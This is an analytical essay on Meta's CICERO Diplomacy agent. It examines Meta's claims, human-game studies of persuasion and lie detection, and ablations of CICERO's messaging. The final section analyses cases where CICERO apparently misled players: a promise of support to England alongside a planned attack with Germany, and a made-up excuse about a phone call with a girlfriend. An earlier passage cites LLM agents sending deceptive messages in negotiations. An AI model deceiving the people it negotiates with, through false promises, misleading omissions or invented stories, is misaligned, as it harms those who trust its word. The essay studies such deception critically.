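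CICERO's intents were lists of moves, which limited how the planner could control the dialogue model. The planner could not decide when to reveal a secret, ask a question or explain a decision. CICERO did all of these things in its messages, but only by imitating people.

These weaknesses may have been less visible in the league than they would be in most formats. The players were anonymous, had no history with one another, and rarely formed long alliances in blitz games, so a program that couldn't plan a relationship was at less of a disadvantage. This is a reason to doubt that CICERO would have scored as well in slow games, even with equally convincing messages.

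### What Meta told the public

Meta AI's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), reports the main results accurately, including the condition that CICERO ranked in the top 10% only among people who played more than one game. Others dropped that condition. Marginal Revolution's *AI Conquers Diplomacy* (2022) says that CICERO ranked in the "top 10% of players", but CICERO placed tenth out of all 83 players, which is the top 12%.

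That post also recommended a video in which CaptainMeme, whom it called a professional Diplomacy player, treats a blitz game as one against "6 other very good players". The North American Diplomacy Federation's news page *Fogel Tops Virtual Diplomacy League* identifies him as Markus Zijlstra, the CICERO author who had helped to start the league, so the compliment did not come from an outsider.

Meta AI also went beyond the evidence in other parts of its announcement. It wrote that CICERO negotiates so well that people "often favored working with CICERO over other human participants". The closest measurement in the paper's supplement is how often a player and someone else coordinated a supported move, meaning that one of them ordered the support and the other actually made the move. CICERO averaged 2.6 of these per game, fewer than the 3.5 averaged by the people in the same games. Players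 may still have preferred to work with CICERO and found the details harder to arrange, but these figures don't support Meta's claim.

The announcement also credits CICERO with deducing that it will need a particular player's support later in the game and planning how to win that player's favor. The paper lists the lack of a very similar ability as a limitation. CICERO's value function could identify a position in which it would probably get help later, and its dialogue model could write friendly messages, but no part of the program connected the two.

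Meta most often described CICERO as "human-level", which is fair if it means better than the average member of this league. Meta also quoted Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, calling such an agent "a true breakthrough for cooperative AI", and hoped that similar technology would one day negotiate on people's behalf. The league provides little evidence for that hope, because its members negotiated only over Diplomacy.

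Meta AI introduced CICERO as a step toward AI that had "mastered" negotiation, persuasion and working with people. A score of 25.8% can't show mastery of any of these, since Diplodocus had averaged 27% against people without sending a message. The author who replied to Zvi was more modest about CICERO's conversation, saying that expert players generally thought its strategy and tactics were extremely strong, perhaps at expert level, but saw room for improvement in its dialogue.

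## Games in which people knew they faced CICERO

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games in which the human players, unlike those in the league, knew beforehand that a program was taking part. Each game had two to four people, who filled 69 of the 168 seats in total. Copies of CICERO filled the other 99.

A game took about three hours and usually ended after fourteen rounds of moves, or seven game years. Players had ten minutes to negotiate each turn, twice as long as in the league. They earned at least $70 a game. Before the talks began, they entered the moves they planned. They marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie. They also guessed which opponents were programs.

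The planned moves were the most valuable addition because they show what people meant to do before anyone had talked to them. But only the human players had the burden of marking messages. On average, each person sent 107 messages and received 134 in a game, or about 17 to mark in every ten-minute turn.

### How the researchers measured promises and persuasion

Wongkamjan and colleagues compared players' messages with their moves using abstract meaning representation, which encodes the meaning of a sentence as structured data that a program can read. They trained a parser to convert text into this form, using 8,878 hand-labeled passages from earlier Diplomacy games. About half of the passages contained nothing about moves.

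Suppose player i tells player j that i will make move a, or agrees when j proposes it. Let F be the orders a player finally submits. Player i has broken a commitment if:

a ∉ F_i

Now suppose that player i suggests move a to player j, and let P be the moves a player had planned before the talks. Player i has persuaded player j if:

a ∈ F_j and a ∉ P_j

For example, if Germany agrees with England to move a fleet to Sweden but uses it to attack England in Norway instead, Germany has broken a commitment. If Germany had planned to move the fleet to the North Sea but moves it to Sweden as England suggested, England has persuaded Germany. The researchers took CICERO's planned moves from the intents behind its messages.

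The definitions of broken commitments and persuasion don't depend on a player's motive. In one game, Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear. France agreed, marked its answer as true, and later moved into Burgundy. This counts as a broken commitment, although France may have changed its mind. Similarly, a player who drops a plan for private reasons counts as persuaded if someone happened to suggest the new move.

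The parser also makes mistakes. Italy once promised to retreat to Budapest if it was driven out of Serbia, and the parser recorded this as a promise to move to Serbia. Experts checked a sample of 4,792 messages and found 28 broken commitments. The detector caught 20 of them, a recall of 0.71, but it also flagged 19 messages in which nobody had broken a commitment, so only about half of its flags were correct, a precision of 0.51. The persuasion detector was better, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72.

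### Who persuaded whom

People were about twice as successful as CICERO at persuading other people.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to CICERO | 5,151 | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| CICERO to person | 6,960 | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 7.0% | 0.6% |

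People and CICERO each tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages. People made roughly 180 attempts to persuade other people, of which 38 (about 21%) succeeded. CICERO made roughly 560 attempts to persuade people, of which 61 (about 11%) succeeded. The difference in success rates is probably too large to be luck, although attempts within one game are not independent.

CICERO's messages were each less likely than a person's to change someone's orders, but CICERO partly made up for this by writing more. It sent each person about 26 messages a game, while people sent one another about 16. As a result, CICERO changed each person's orders about 0.22 times a game, compared with 0.27 times for another person, a difference that a player would hardly have noticed.

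Players knew that a program was taking part, which may have caused some of the gap. A person may ignore even a good offer if they suspect it comes from a program. The study had no comparison games in which people weren't told, so it can't separate distrust of programs from CICERO's weakness as a persuader. CICERO's design may also have lowered its success rate. It tends to suggest moves that the other player is likely to accept, and a suggestion can't count as persuasion if the player was already planning to make that move.

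People broke more commitments per message than CICERO did, but the detector's errors make the size of this difference uncertain. In the experts' sample, it wrongly flagged about 0.4% of messages, which would account for half of CICERO's rate with people. If it makes this mistake equally often with everyone, the real difference is larger than the table suggests. But the parser sometimes produces a spurious move when a player just writes "Sure", so the detector may have wrongly flagged people more often if they gave more short answers.

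*Cooperate to Compete* (2026), a more recent study in which people played a different game of conquest against language models, also found that people kept their agreements less often than the programs did. But the models' recorded reasoning revealed deceptive messages in 20.2% of negotiations for the study's standard agents and 31.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. There is no such record of people's reasoning, so their deception can't be measured in the same way.

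### Whom people distrusted

People marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages to them as lies, but only 7.1% of messages from other people. Yet the detector found that CICERO broke fewer commitments per message than the human players did. In a survey after the games, 45% of respondents agreed that the human players had communicated transparently, and 17% agreed that the programs had.

These suspicions were poor guides to actual lies. People marked 45 of their own messages to other people as lies, and the recipients suspected five of them. Since recipients suspected 7.1% of messages from people, they would have caught about three lies by picking the same number of messages at random. CICERO's messages may have looked dishonest because they were inconsistent, or because people expected a program to deceive them.

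People also lied more to CICERO than to one another. Wongkamjan and colleagues report 273 lies to CICERO and 45 to other people, or 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages people sent. These percentages exaggerate the difference because people sent more than twice as many messages to CICERO. Lies made up 5.3% of people's messages to CICERO and 2.0% of their messages to one another. This gap is still large, which suggests that the secrecy of the original league helped CICERO by protecting it from the additional lies.

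People broke slightly fewer commitments with CICERO than with one another. However, the detector used to find broken commitments could only check promised moves, and many lies are about friendship or future plans instead. For example, a person playing Italy falsely told CICERO, which was playing Turkey, that Italy was open to working together against Austria.

### Spotting the program

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can "reliably (but not perfectly)" identify CICERO. They measured this with an F-score, which combines precision, the share of a player's accusations that were correct, with recall, the share of programs the player found:

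F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The average F-score was 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end of the game. People who had never played against CICERO before reached 0.77, and returning players did better.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because most opponents were CICERO. In a game with three people, each person faces two other people and four copies of CICERO. A player who labels all six opponents as CICERO has a precision of 4/6 and a recall of 1, which gives an F-score of 0.80. A player who tosses a coin for each opponent would get about 0.57.

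If the F-score measures how well people picked out CICERO, as the paper's description suggests, people began with about the score they would get by tossing a coin and ended with about the score they would get by accusing everyone. They may have learned to recognize CICERO's writing, or just realized that most of the players were programs. The number of people wrongly accused would help show which explanation is right. In the survey, 29% of respondents agreed that they could identify all the programs, and 33% disagreed.

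The results still make it doubtful that CICERO could have gone unnoticed in the league if its opponents had been looking for a program.

### Twenty wins with 59% of the seats

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, and Wongkamjan and colleagues write that it "nearly always wins". But several copies of CICERO played in every game, and a win by any of them counted. If all players had been equally good, CICERO's 99 seats would have given it 59% of the wins, or about 14. The chance of its winning 20 or more would have been:

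P(X ≥ 20) = Σ C(24, k) × 0.589^k × 0.411^(24 − k), for k from 20 to 24

This comes to about 1%, so CICERO was very probably better than these human players. Each CICERO seat won 20% of the time and each human seat 6%, a ratio of about 3.5, but with only four human wins, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 14.

Supply centers are a more complete measure because they include every player's result. Averaged over the seven powers, CICERO finished with 6.0 centers and people with 3.3, little more than they started with. An equal split would give each player 4.9. CICERO had the higher average with every power, by margins ranging from 0.2 centers as Italy to 6.9 as Austria.

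Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people did relatively well with powers that require careful coordination of fleets and armies, such as Italy. Turkey doesn't fit this explanation well, because it also needs both fleets and armies, yet people averaged 1.1 centers with it and CICERO averaged 6.9. These averages come from few games (people played France 14 times and England five), so differences between powers may be mostly luck.

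A game with four CICEROs is also a different test from a game with one, because CICERO, like DORA, may have an advantage among copies of itself. It can probably predict those copies better than it can predict people who know they are playing a program and are willing to lie to it.

The human players were more persuasive than CICERO, but they had few chances to persuade each other. On average, a person faced two people and four CICEROs. Only 8% of all messages went from one person to another, while 48% went from one CICERO to another. A skilled negotiator could spend a whole game talking mostly to CICEROs, which accepted fewer than one suggestion in ten.

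The extra copies could also have lowered each CICERO's results, because they were playing against one another. If CICERO is stronger than most people, it should win less often at a table with three other CICEROs than at one with six people. The two effects work in opposite directions, and the study doesn't show which is larger. A game between one CICERO and six people who knew they were facing it would be a much cleaner test.

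### Tactics or talk

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that CICERO wins through tactics and has not mastered communication. Their main evidence from the human games is that CICERO gained more centers than the human players but was less persuasive. They also ran 180 games among copies of CICERO and found that changing the messages it could send made little difference to its results.

Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), "If you pay attention to what it's saying over the game, it's garbage." He adds that the messages don't reflect what CICERO is doing. The study's figures don't support that second claim very well, because when CICERO named a specific move, its orders contradicted its messages less often than people's did. May's criticism fits longer conversations better, where CICERO's messages can be inconsistent with what it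 has already told someone.

There is good evidence that CICERO is tactically strong, consistent with the no-press results. The evidence that its messages contributed little is weaker, because the measures miss much of what a message can do. For example, a friendly exchange might convince Germany to leave CICERO alone for three years without any move CICERO suggested appearing in Germany's orders. The detectors also use only the previous message as context, so they miss agreements that players work out over a long exchange.

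The researchers acknowledge this, along with the small number of games and the uneven spread of powers. They also suggest that ten minutes may have been too short for inexperienced players to handle so many messages early in the game. More time might have improved people's negotiation, and perhaps their results. This seriously limits the comparison of communication skills, especially because CICERO could hold six conversations without having to mark any of them.

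CICERO could send messages in all 24 games, so the results can't show how many centers it would have won against people without messaging. The researchers planned five to ten more games against people in which CICERO could send only messages about moves. These games would have tested their conclusion directly, but neither of their two follow-up papers reports them.

In games between people, negotiation is associated with success. Li and colleagues used a language model to label eight negotiation tactics in webDiplomacy messages, from discussing moves to apologizing. All eight were associated with gaining supply centers in the same game year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). Eventual winners also used more of these tactics than losers who held the same number of centers.

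These correlations are modest, since one of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in gains. Causation may also run partly in the other direction, because a player whose attack is going well has more to discuss and more people who want to talk. Still, CICERO's success with weak persuasion doesn't show that persuasion is unimportant in Diplomacy, because a program with CICERO's tactics and a good human player's persuasion might do better.

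### Using CICERO to spot lies

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, turned CICERO's value function into a tool for detecting deceptive offers. Suppose player j proposes that i make the moves p_i, and promises to make the moves p_j in return. Without the deal, i would probably play a_i, and j might secretly intend a_j. The tool calculates three numbers from each player's estimated future score, u:

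Bait = u_i(p_i, p_j) − u_i(a_i, p_j)

Switch = u_i(p_i, p_j) − u_i(p_i, a_j)

Edge = u_j(p_i, a_j) − u_j(a_i, a_j)

When player j makes player i a promise, bait is what i gains by accepting if j keeps it, switch is what i loses if j breaks it, and edge is what j gains when i falls for the trick. In the paper's example, Austria asks Italy to support its army in Serbia and promises to keep the army there. Italy would otherwise attack Vienna. The offer looks worth 0.054 to Italy (bait), but if Austria attacks Trieste instead, Italy ends up 0.102 worse off than if Austria had kept its word (switch). Austria gains 0.011 from Italy's cooperation (edge).

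A classifier then combines these numbers with the wording of the message. The researchers trained and tested it on twelve games between people who had marked their own lies. In a test set of 1,000 messages containing 80 lies, it correctly flagged 19 lies and wrongly flagged one truthful message, for a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.24. The players in those games had caught about a fifth of the lies, but only a quarter of their suspicions were correct.

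The comparison with a language model was less demanding. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, flagged 45.5% of messages as lies and was right 9.5% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. This result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

The training and test messages also came from the same twelve games, so the classifier could have learned some habits of individual players. On webDiplomacy's much larger set of games, human reviewers agreed with the classifier on 73% of the messages it flagged. The paper doesn't test the same classifier without bait, switch and edge, so it is unclear how much of its precision came from CICERO's estimates and how much from the messages' wording.

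The tool depends on concrete offers, and 41 of the 61 lies it missed contained no proposed move that it could evaluate. When the researchers kept only messages that proposed moves, recall rose to 0.41 and precision fell to 0.87. They have not tried the tool in live games, where a warning might help a player avoid a trap or make them suspicious of a useful ally.

### CICERO as an adviser

In another follow-up, CICERO gave advice to its human opponents. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran twelve games with 41 players, some of whom had never played Diplomacy. Each turn, the software randomly gave each person suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. CICERO filled the remaining seats.

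| Players | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% | 6.3% |
| Experienced players | 6.4% | 3.4% |

People accepted CICERO's suggested moves more often than its suggested messages, which fits the view that it is better at tactics than at conversation. But the acceptance rate for messages understates how much people used them. When CICERO suggested "bounce in Galicia again?", one player wrote "Do you want to bounce in Galicia again?", using the idea without accepting the exact text. A player also needs only one set of orders per turn but can send any number of messages, and so loses little by turning down a suggested message.

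Gu and colleagues estimated the effect of the advice on supply centers, allowing for each player's power and experience. Players gained most when they received both kinds of advice. Getting no advice was associated with a loss of about 0.05 centers a turn. Message advice alone was associated with worse results, perhaps because CICERO's suggested messages supported a plan the player couldn't see.

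Advice seems to have helped the novices compete. In four of the five games where novices received both kinds of advice, they finished with more centers than they started with. In the fifth, one was eliminated. But five games is a small sample, and the advice changed from turn to turn, so no group of novices played whole games without it for comparison.

CICERO won eight of the twelve games, which Gu and colleagues describe as dominating. If the 41 people filled 41 of the 84 seats and all players were equally skilled, CICERO would have won about six games on average, and eight or more about 22% of the time. Some of its opponents were also using its advice, so the result is a poor measure of how well CICERO plays against unaided people.

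Experienced players found CICERO's move advice short-sighted when it depended on cooperation between allies. It sometimes recommended attacking a power that the player wanted as a partner. In one game, a player controlling Italy had taken Warsaw and expected Russia to take it back. CICERO suggested answering Russia's complaint with "I thought you were lying". The player ignored Russia, asked Turkey to support the unit in Warsaw, and kept the city.

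## Experiments that switched CICERO's messages off

CICERO could send messages in every game it played against people, so its scores in those games cannot show how much of its success came from talking. Meta's researchers and Wongkamjan's team both studied this with ablations, experiments that disable one part of a program, in this case CICERO's messages, and measure what changes. The opponents were all programs, except in one comparison that used positions from the league, and the results depended heavily on which program CICERO played.

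### Orders before and after the talking

In the supplement to the CICERO paper, Brown and colleagues took the positions from CICERO's 40 league games and compared its final orders with the ones it would have given at the start of each turn, before any player had sent a message. They also worked out what Diplodocus-High, the no-press program, would have ordered in the same positions. The table shows averages per game. A coordinated support move is one where the two players' orders matched.

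| Orders | Supports given to other powers | Supports, given or received, that changed the outcome | Coordinated support moves, given or received |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO before talking | 5.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| CICERO after talking | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Diplodocus-High, ignoring messages | 7.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Human players | 6.9 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

Over the 40 games, talking raised CICERO's coordinated support moves from 83 to 104, or about one extra every two games. That closed a little over a third of the gap between its first plans and the human average. The remaining gap is more striking because CICERO's high scores suggest that it usually had more units than the people did. Diplodocus-High would have given the most support, but less of it would have mattered because it ignored the other players' stated plans.

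The comparison probably understates the effect of talking, because it changes only CICERO's orders and keeps the orders the other players gave after talking to CICERO. If CICERO planned from the start to support a German move into Denmark, and then talked Germany into making that move, the support counts as coordinated even in the "before" row. The comparison also misses truces, since two players can leave each other alone without ordering any support. It also doesn't measure how many points the 21 extra support moves were worth.

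### One program among six copies of another

Brown and colleagues measured points in simulated blitz games that ended in 1908, running 280 games for each pairing of one program against six copies of another. The six copies were either CICERO or an imitation agent, which chose its orders and the plans behind its messages by predicting what a highly rated webDiplomacy player would do. A program exactly as strong as its opponents would average 14.3% of the points, and the reported margins of error are all below two percentage points. A dash marks a pairing without a reported result. The researchers tested fewer programs against six CICEROs because those games took so much computation.

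| Lone program | Against six imitation agents | Against six CICEROs |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| CICERO, sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| CICERO, reading messages but sending none | 13.7% | – |
| CICERO, neither reading nor sending | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| CICERO without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| CICERO with a value function learned only from human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
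| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Imitation agent, sending more messages | 23.6% | 4.8% |
| Imitation agent, sending none | 1.1% | – |
| Diplodocus-High | 11.3% | – |

Against imitation agents, CICERO scored more than double par when it could send messages and slightly below par when it was silent. Nearly all of the benefit came from sending messages, not reading them, since a silent CICERO that could read messages scored only about three points higher than one that ignored them. Quadrupling the number of messages it sent added another 18 points, about as much as the original messages had.

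People in the league played against the more talkative version of CICERO, which waited only 15 seconds before sending a message instead of copying the longer delays typical of human players. The researchers turned off this shorter wait in most of the simulated games to make the comparison with the imitation agent fairer. CICERO's league average of 25.8% should therefore be compared with the 50.4% in the table rather than the 32.0%.

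Diplodocus-High's result bears on Andrew Goff's doubt about whether a program with good tactics would get a decent start once the other players could talk. It had averaged 27% against people when nobody could send messages, but it scored below par as the only silent player in games with six imitation agents. Its tactics were presumably as good as before, but the other players could now make deals with one another and not with it.

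### Why chatter worked on imitation agents

The content of CICERO's messages did not visibly affect its score against imitation agents. CICERO scored 32.0% with message filters and intents, which tie messages to its planned moves. It scored 35.5% without either, and 35.8% with intents but no nonsense filters. The talkative version also scored slightly higher without intents and filters, at 52.0%. These gains are small enough to be luck.

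This is surprising because many of the unfiltered messages must have been nonsense. In eleven games that CICERO's developers ran against people, experts labeled about a quarter of 1,810 messages as nonsense. But the filters also reduced the number of messages CICERO sent, and Brown and colleagues found that a program's score against imitation agents rose almost in step with the number of messages it sent.

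They attribute this to the human games the imitation agents learned from, in which players who send each other many friendly messages also tend to treat each other well on the board. An imitation agent picks up this pattern without learning why it exists, so it behaves well toward any player who sends it enough friendly messages. CICERO's own imitation model made the same kind of mistake when Russia thanked England for an agreement that England had never made. Even an unsophisticated program can exploit this, since the imitation agent gained nine points just by writing more.

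Brown and colleagues warn that playing against imitation agents "may not be a reliable way of evaluating" changes to a program's dialogue. This warning seems too mild, because a developer who trusted these scores would have removed the intents and filters and made CICERO write as much as possible. People might well have punished the result. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that a person who gets a confused message may ask for an explanation, which can lead to further mistakes, or may work with somebody else. There is also some direct evidence that filtering improved the messages. Experts compared messages that had passed CICERO's value filter with ones it had rejected in 127 situations, and they preferred the messages that had passed 62% of the time.

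The pattern in the human games is probably partly real, though. It is hard to form an alliance with someone who never writes, and webDiplomacy's best players send far more messages than average. Some of those extra messages may well help them win. The imitation agents' mistake was to treat friendly messages as enough, regardless of their content or what the sender stood to gain from an attack.

### What talk was worth among CICEROs

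Against six CICEROs, extra messages made almost no difference. The talkative version gained 1.4 points, barely more than the reported margin of error of 1.2, and the talkative imitation agent gained 0.3, within its margin. CICERO's planner takes into account what a player would gain by breaking a promise, so many friendly messages have less influence on its predictions.

But CICERO did worse when it neither read nor sent messages. It scored 10.5%, compared with the 14.3% it must average against copies of itself. The drop was about a quarter of its score and nearly four times the margin of error. It is unclear how much of the drop came from not writing and how much from ignoring what the others wrote, because there is no result for a CICERO that could read but not write.

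Whether messages or planning contributed more to CICERO's strength depends on its opponents. When the value function it used for planning was trained only on human games instead of through self-play, CICERO lost about six points against both imitation agents and copies of itself. That was a third of what it lost without messages against the imitation agents, but more than it lost without them against the copies.

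### Seven CICEROs, three of them talking

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games in which CICERO played all seven powers. In each game, they randomly chose three powers that could send messages and made the other four play without any. The three talkers all used the same kind of message, with 60 games for each kind:

- CICERO's ordinary messages
- only those of its messages that concerned game actions, such as moves
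- random messages from old Diplomacy games, matched to the year and to the powers sending and receiving them

Messages about game actions did best, but they added only 0.2 supply centers compared with random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), so the difference may well be zero. Playing France added 2.8 centers compared with playing Russia, the median power (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.6). Wongkamjan and colleagues see this as support for their view that tactics drive CICERO's results.

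However, the 0.2-center gain is over random messages, not silence. If CICERO benefited mainly from sending any message at all, as it did with the imitation agents, random messages could have provided most of the benefit. A more direct test would compare the three powers that sent messages with the four silent powers in the same games. In the one game whose result the researchers print as an example, France, Germany and Turkey sent messages and finished with a combined 23 of the 34 centers. A single game proves nothing, but the same comparison across all 180 games would be informative.

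The comparison with France also shows less than it seems to. The games varied the messages and the starting position but not tactical ability, which was the same for all seven players. Players are assigned France by luck, and a real skill could easily be worth less than 2.8 centers. The upper end of the interval for messages, 0.9 centers, is nearly a fifth of what an average player holds at the end of a game.

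CICERO's messages gained it little in games against other copies of CICERO. But they were half as likely as a person's to persuade people, so a better negotiator might gain much more. The games therefore don't support Duffy and colleagues, who cite this research as a sign that specialized training in communication may matter less than people had thought.

### People are neither kind of opponent

Meta's simulations and the 180 games are fairly consistent. In both, what CICERO wrote had little measurable effect on its results against other programs. How much it wrote made a very large difference against imitation agents but very little against other CICEROs. The 180 games did not measure how much CICERO gained by writing rather than staying silent, and only Meta's simulations suggest that it gained something even against its own copies.

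People could react differently from both. They can notice that a friendly neighbor keeps writing nonsense, which didn't seem to affect the imitation agents, or resent being ignored and refuse to help two game years later.

The experiments leave a wide range of possible scores for CICERO without messages in the league against people. With messages, it averaged 50.4% against imitation agents, 25.8% against people and 15.7% against other CICEROs. If being unable to read or send messages had reduced its score against people by the same proportion as against imitation agents, its league average would have fallen to about 5.5%, far below an even one-seventh share. With the proportional drop seen against CICEROs, it would still have averaged about 17%. These are rough calculations, and the true figure for people need not lie between them.

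No published study appears to have tested a silenced CICERO against people in full-press games. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned moves-only games, but these would have restricted CICERO's messages without silencing it. In the closest randomized experiment with people, Gu and colleagues switched CICERO's suggested messages on and off for human players from turn to turn. The players rejected more than nine out of ten of those messages, so the experiment shows little about what the messages would have achieved if sent.

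In the collection by Dharna and colleagues, Markus Zijlstra recalls that CICERO occasionally stopped replying. It went quiet before an attack, and it sometimes failed to answer an ally who had rejected its plan and suggested a worse one. People often forgave these silences once CICERO made excuses, which a player who never sends messages cannot do.

A proper test would enter three versions of CICERO in a blitz league, each as the only AI in a game with six people: the normal program, one that reads messages but never sends any, and one that sends friendly messages unrelated to its plans. The friendly version is needed because a silent player in a five-minute negotiation looks like someone who has left the keyboard, and people might attack it just for that. If the friendly version beat the silent one, friendliness alone would earn points. If the normal version beat the friendly one, its proposals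 and coordination with allies would also earn points. If the silent version still averaged around 25%, planning alone could explain the league result.

Meta has released CICERO's code, so other researchers could run this test, but it would take many games. If single-game scores have a standard deviation of about 25 points, as they seem to have had in CICERO's blitz games, reliably detecting a fall from 25.8% to par would take about 75 games with each version. Detecting a fall to 20% would take about 290 with each. For comparison, CICERO's forty league games took eight weeks.

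## Alliances, lies and betrayal in game records and players' accounts

Records of games between people show which alliances lasted, which ended in an attack, and what the players wrote to each other beforehand. They help in judging whether CICERO was largely honest, as Meta described it, or an expert liar, as its critics called it.

### Cheerful before the attack

*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* draws on 145,000 messages from 249 online games, but it identifies allies and betrayers from their orders alone. Supporting another player's unit counts as friendly, while invading that player's territory or supporting someone else against them counts as hostile. When two units block each other from an empty region, this counts as neither, because allies sometimes arrange such blocks to keep the region empty.

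The researchers counted two players as friends if they had supported each other over at least three seasons (spring or fall turns). They counted a friendship as betrayed if it ended in at least two hostile acts, and called the player who attacked first the betrayer. They matched each betrayal with a friendship of similar length, at a similar stage of the game, that never broke down. They compared the messages players sent before the last friendly act, while the victim was still cooperating.

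In one game, Germany proposed a joint campaign to Austria, its ally for most of the game. Austria called it "a perfect plan", thanked Germany warmly and immediately invaded. Other betrayers also expressed more positive sentiment than comparable players in lasting friendships, and they used fewer planning words, such as "next" and "thereafter", than their victims. As the attack approached, betrayers became less polite, while victims became more polite and made more requests.

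These average differences are a poor guide to any one friendship. A classifier using them told seasons in doomed friendships from seasons in lasting ones with 57% accuracy, compared with 52% for always choosing the more common answer. In a second test, the classifier had to pick out the season just before a doomed friendship's last friendly act from all the earlier ones, and its F-score was 0.31. Flagging every season would have scored about 0.25, since 14% of the seasons were correct answers.

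The paper describes the classifier as better than the human victims at anticipating betrayal, but the comparison is unfair to the victims. A player who saw an attack coming and stopped cooperating early would often not appear in the data as a victim, which left victims who had missed the signs. The researchers deliberately gave the classifier no information about the board, although a sensible player would check whether an ally could gain from attacking.

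### Lies that the senders marked

An attack on an ally doesn't reveal whether the attacker had lied, so for *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) had players label messages during the game. Across twelve games and 17,289 messages, a chat program delivered each message only after its sender had marked it as true or a lie. The recipient then marked whether it seemed true. The players ranged from beginners to top-ranked competitors, and a game could last a month. They earned at least $40 for finishing, and a $10 bonus for the most successful lies may have slightly encouraged lying.

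Players lied less than Diplomacy's reputation suggests. In the nine games used to train lie-detection models, senders marked 591 of 13,132 messages as lies, or 4.5%. Recipients suspected 566 messages, but often not the same ones. In the two test games, players caught 42 of 207 lies. The best model, which used the earlier conversation and the two players' relative strength, caught 38. Both missed 137. The paper with these counts also states that people spot 88.3% of lies. That figure doesn't fit the counts and may refer to people's accuracy over all messages.

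Lies about specific orders were easier to catch than lies about the relationship between players. Half of the lies that both the players and the model caught contained the word "support". Players could also catch a lie by checking it with somebody else. They tended to miss false promises of a long alliance, elaborate apologies, and attempts to blame another country's misinformation.

In one game, Italy won a commanding position with a few well-timed lies. It offered England a long-term alliance against France, later talked England into betraying Germany, and then attacked England. When the remaining players united against it, Italy told each of them separately that it would accept a draw. They believed this, and Italy eliminated Austria. Senders marked only 8% of the messages in that game as lies. In another game, Russia broke two promises in a row. Other players then took its apologies for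 lies too, and it soon collapsed.

### What Meta and its critics meant by honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled CICERO's dialogue to make it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They based this on its use of intents. On its project page, Meta also presented honesty as one of CICERO's strengths. Mike Lewis, who worked on CICERO, posted that Meta had designed it to "never intentionally backstab" and explained that its messages matched the actions it currently planned.

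Park, Goldstein and colleagues studied CICERO's game logs and concluded in *AI Deception* that Meta's claims were false. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than telling the truth. A program can meet this definition without having beliefs or intentions. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also calls CICERO deceptive, because of what it led other players to accept rather than what its designers intended.

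Much of the disagreement comes from these different standards. Meta compared a message with CICERO's plan at that moment, while its critics looked at what happened to the person who believed the message. When a player receives a promise and is then attacked, the attacker may have lied, changed plans later, or left out something important. The messages and orders in the game logs are better evidence for some of these explanations than for others.

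| What may have happened | What would establish it | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| A lie when spoken | The speaker's plan or knowledge at that moment | Proof only if the statement was about a known fact |
| A later change of plan | The original plan and the final orders | A broken promise, but not when the plan changed |
| A misleading omission | What the speaker knew and held back | The silence, but not the reason for it |

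### The North Sea and the phone call

*AI Deception* takes its main example from a game in which CICERO played France. CICERO suggested to Germany that one of them invade the North Sea, which England occupied, and Germany agreed to do it. CICERO then offered England an alliance and promised to support it in the North Sea, which England gladly accepted. Afterward, CICERO wrote to Germany, "Move to the North Sea, England thinks I'm supporting him." CICERO finished the game with more than twice as many supply centers as the runner-up.

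Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind cannot explain this, because CICERO approached England only after planning the attack with Germany. If a person had sent these messages in this order, almost everyone would call the promise a lie. But CICERO recalculated its plans after every message, so it could have switched to supporting England and then back within minutes. The promise could also have been a mistake that its filters missed. The published exchange doesn't include the intent behind each message, which one would need to tell these explanations apart.

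If any of these explanations is right, CICERO was not lying when it made the promise, but it still misled England by omission. By the time it wrote to Germany again, it was using England's trust as a reason to attack, and the published messages contain no warning to England that the plan had changed.

CICERO could benefit from another player's false belief without aiming to create it. It predicted England's moves from the board and their conversation, so after promising England support, it could predict that England would play less cautiously. Its planner could then choose an attack that exploited this, whether the promise had been sincere, mistaken or neither.

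In another game, CICERO played Austria and attacked Russia despite an agreement not to. When Russia asked why, CICERO answered that, "to be honest", it had expected Russia to take easy gains in Turkey and then stab Austria. The messages and moves show that CICERO broke the agreement, but it could simply have changed its plan. Its explanation is weak evidence of the real reason, because CICERO explained its decisions only by imitating people.

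The clearest falsehood came after a technical failure took CICERO offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend, which a change of plan can't explain. *AI Deception* suggests that the reply may have won the player's trust, and its appendix states that this was CICERO's goal. The first claim is plausible, but the message isn't enough to establish the second, because the dialogue model may simply have produced a typical human answer.

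People also invent personal details in Diplomacy. In one of the games that Peskov and colleagues studied, Germany gained Austria's trust by making up a story about having been a Boy Scout in Maine. Researchers could have asked the German player why, but CICERO's intents listed only moves, so they don't show why it told its story about the phone call.

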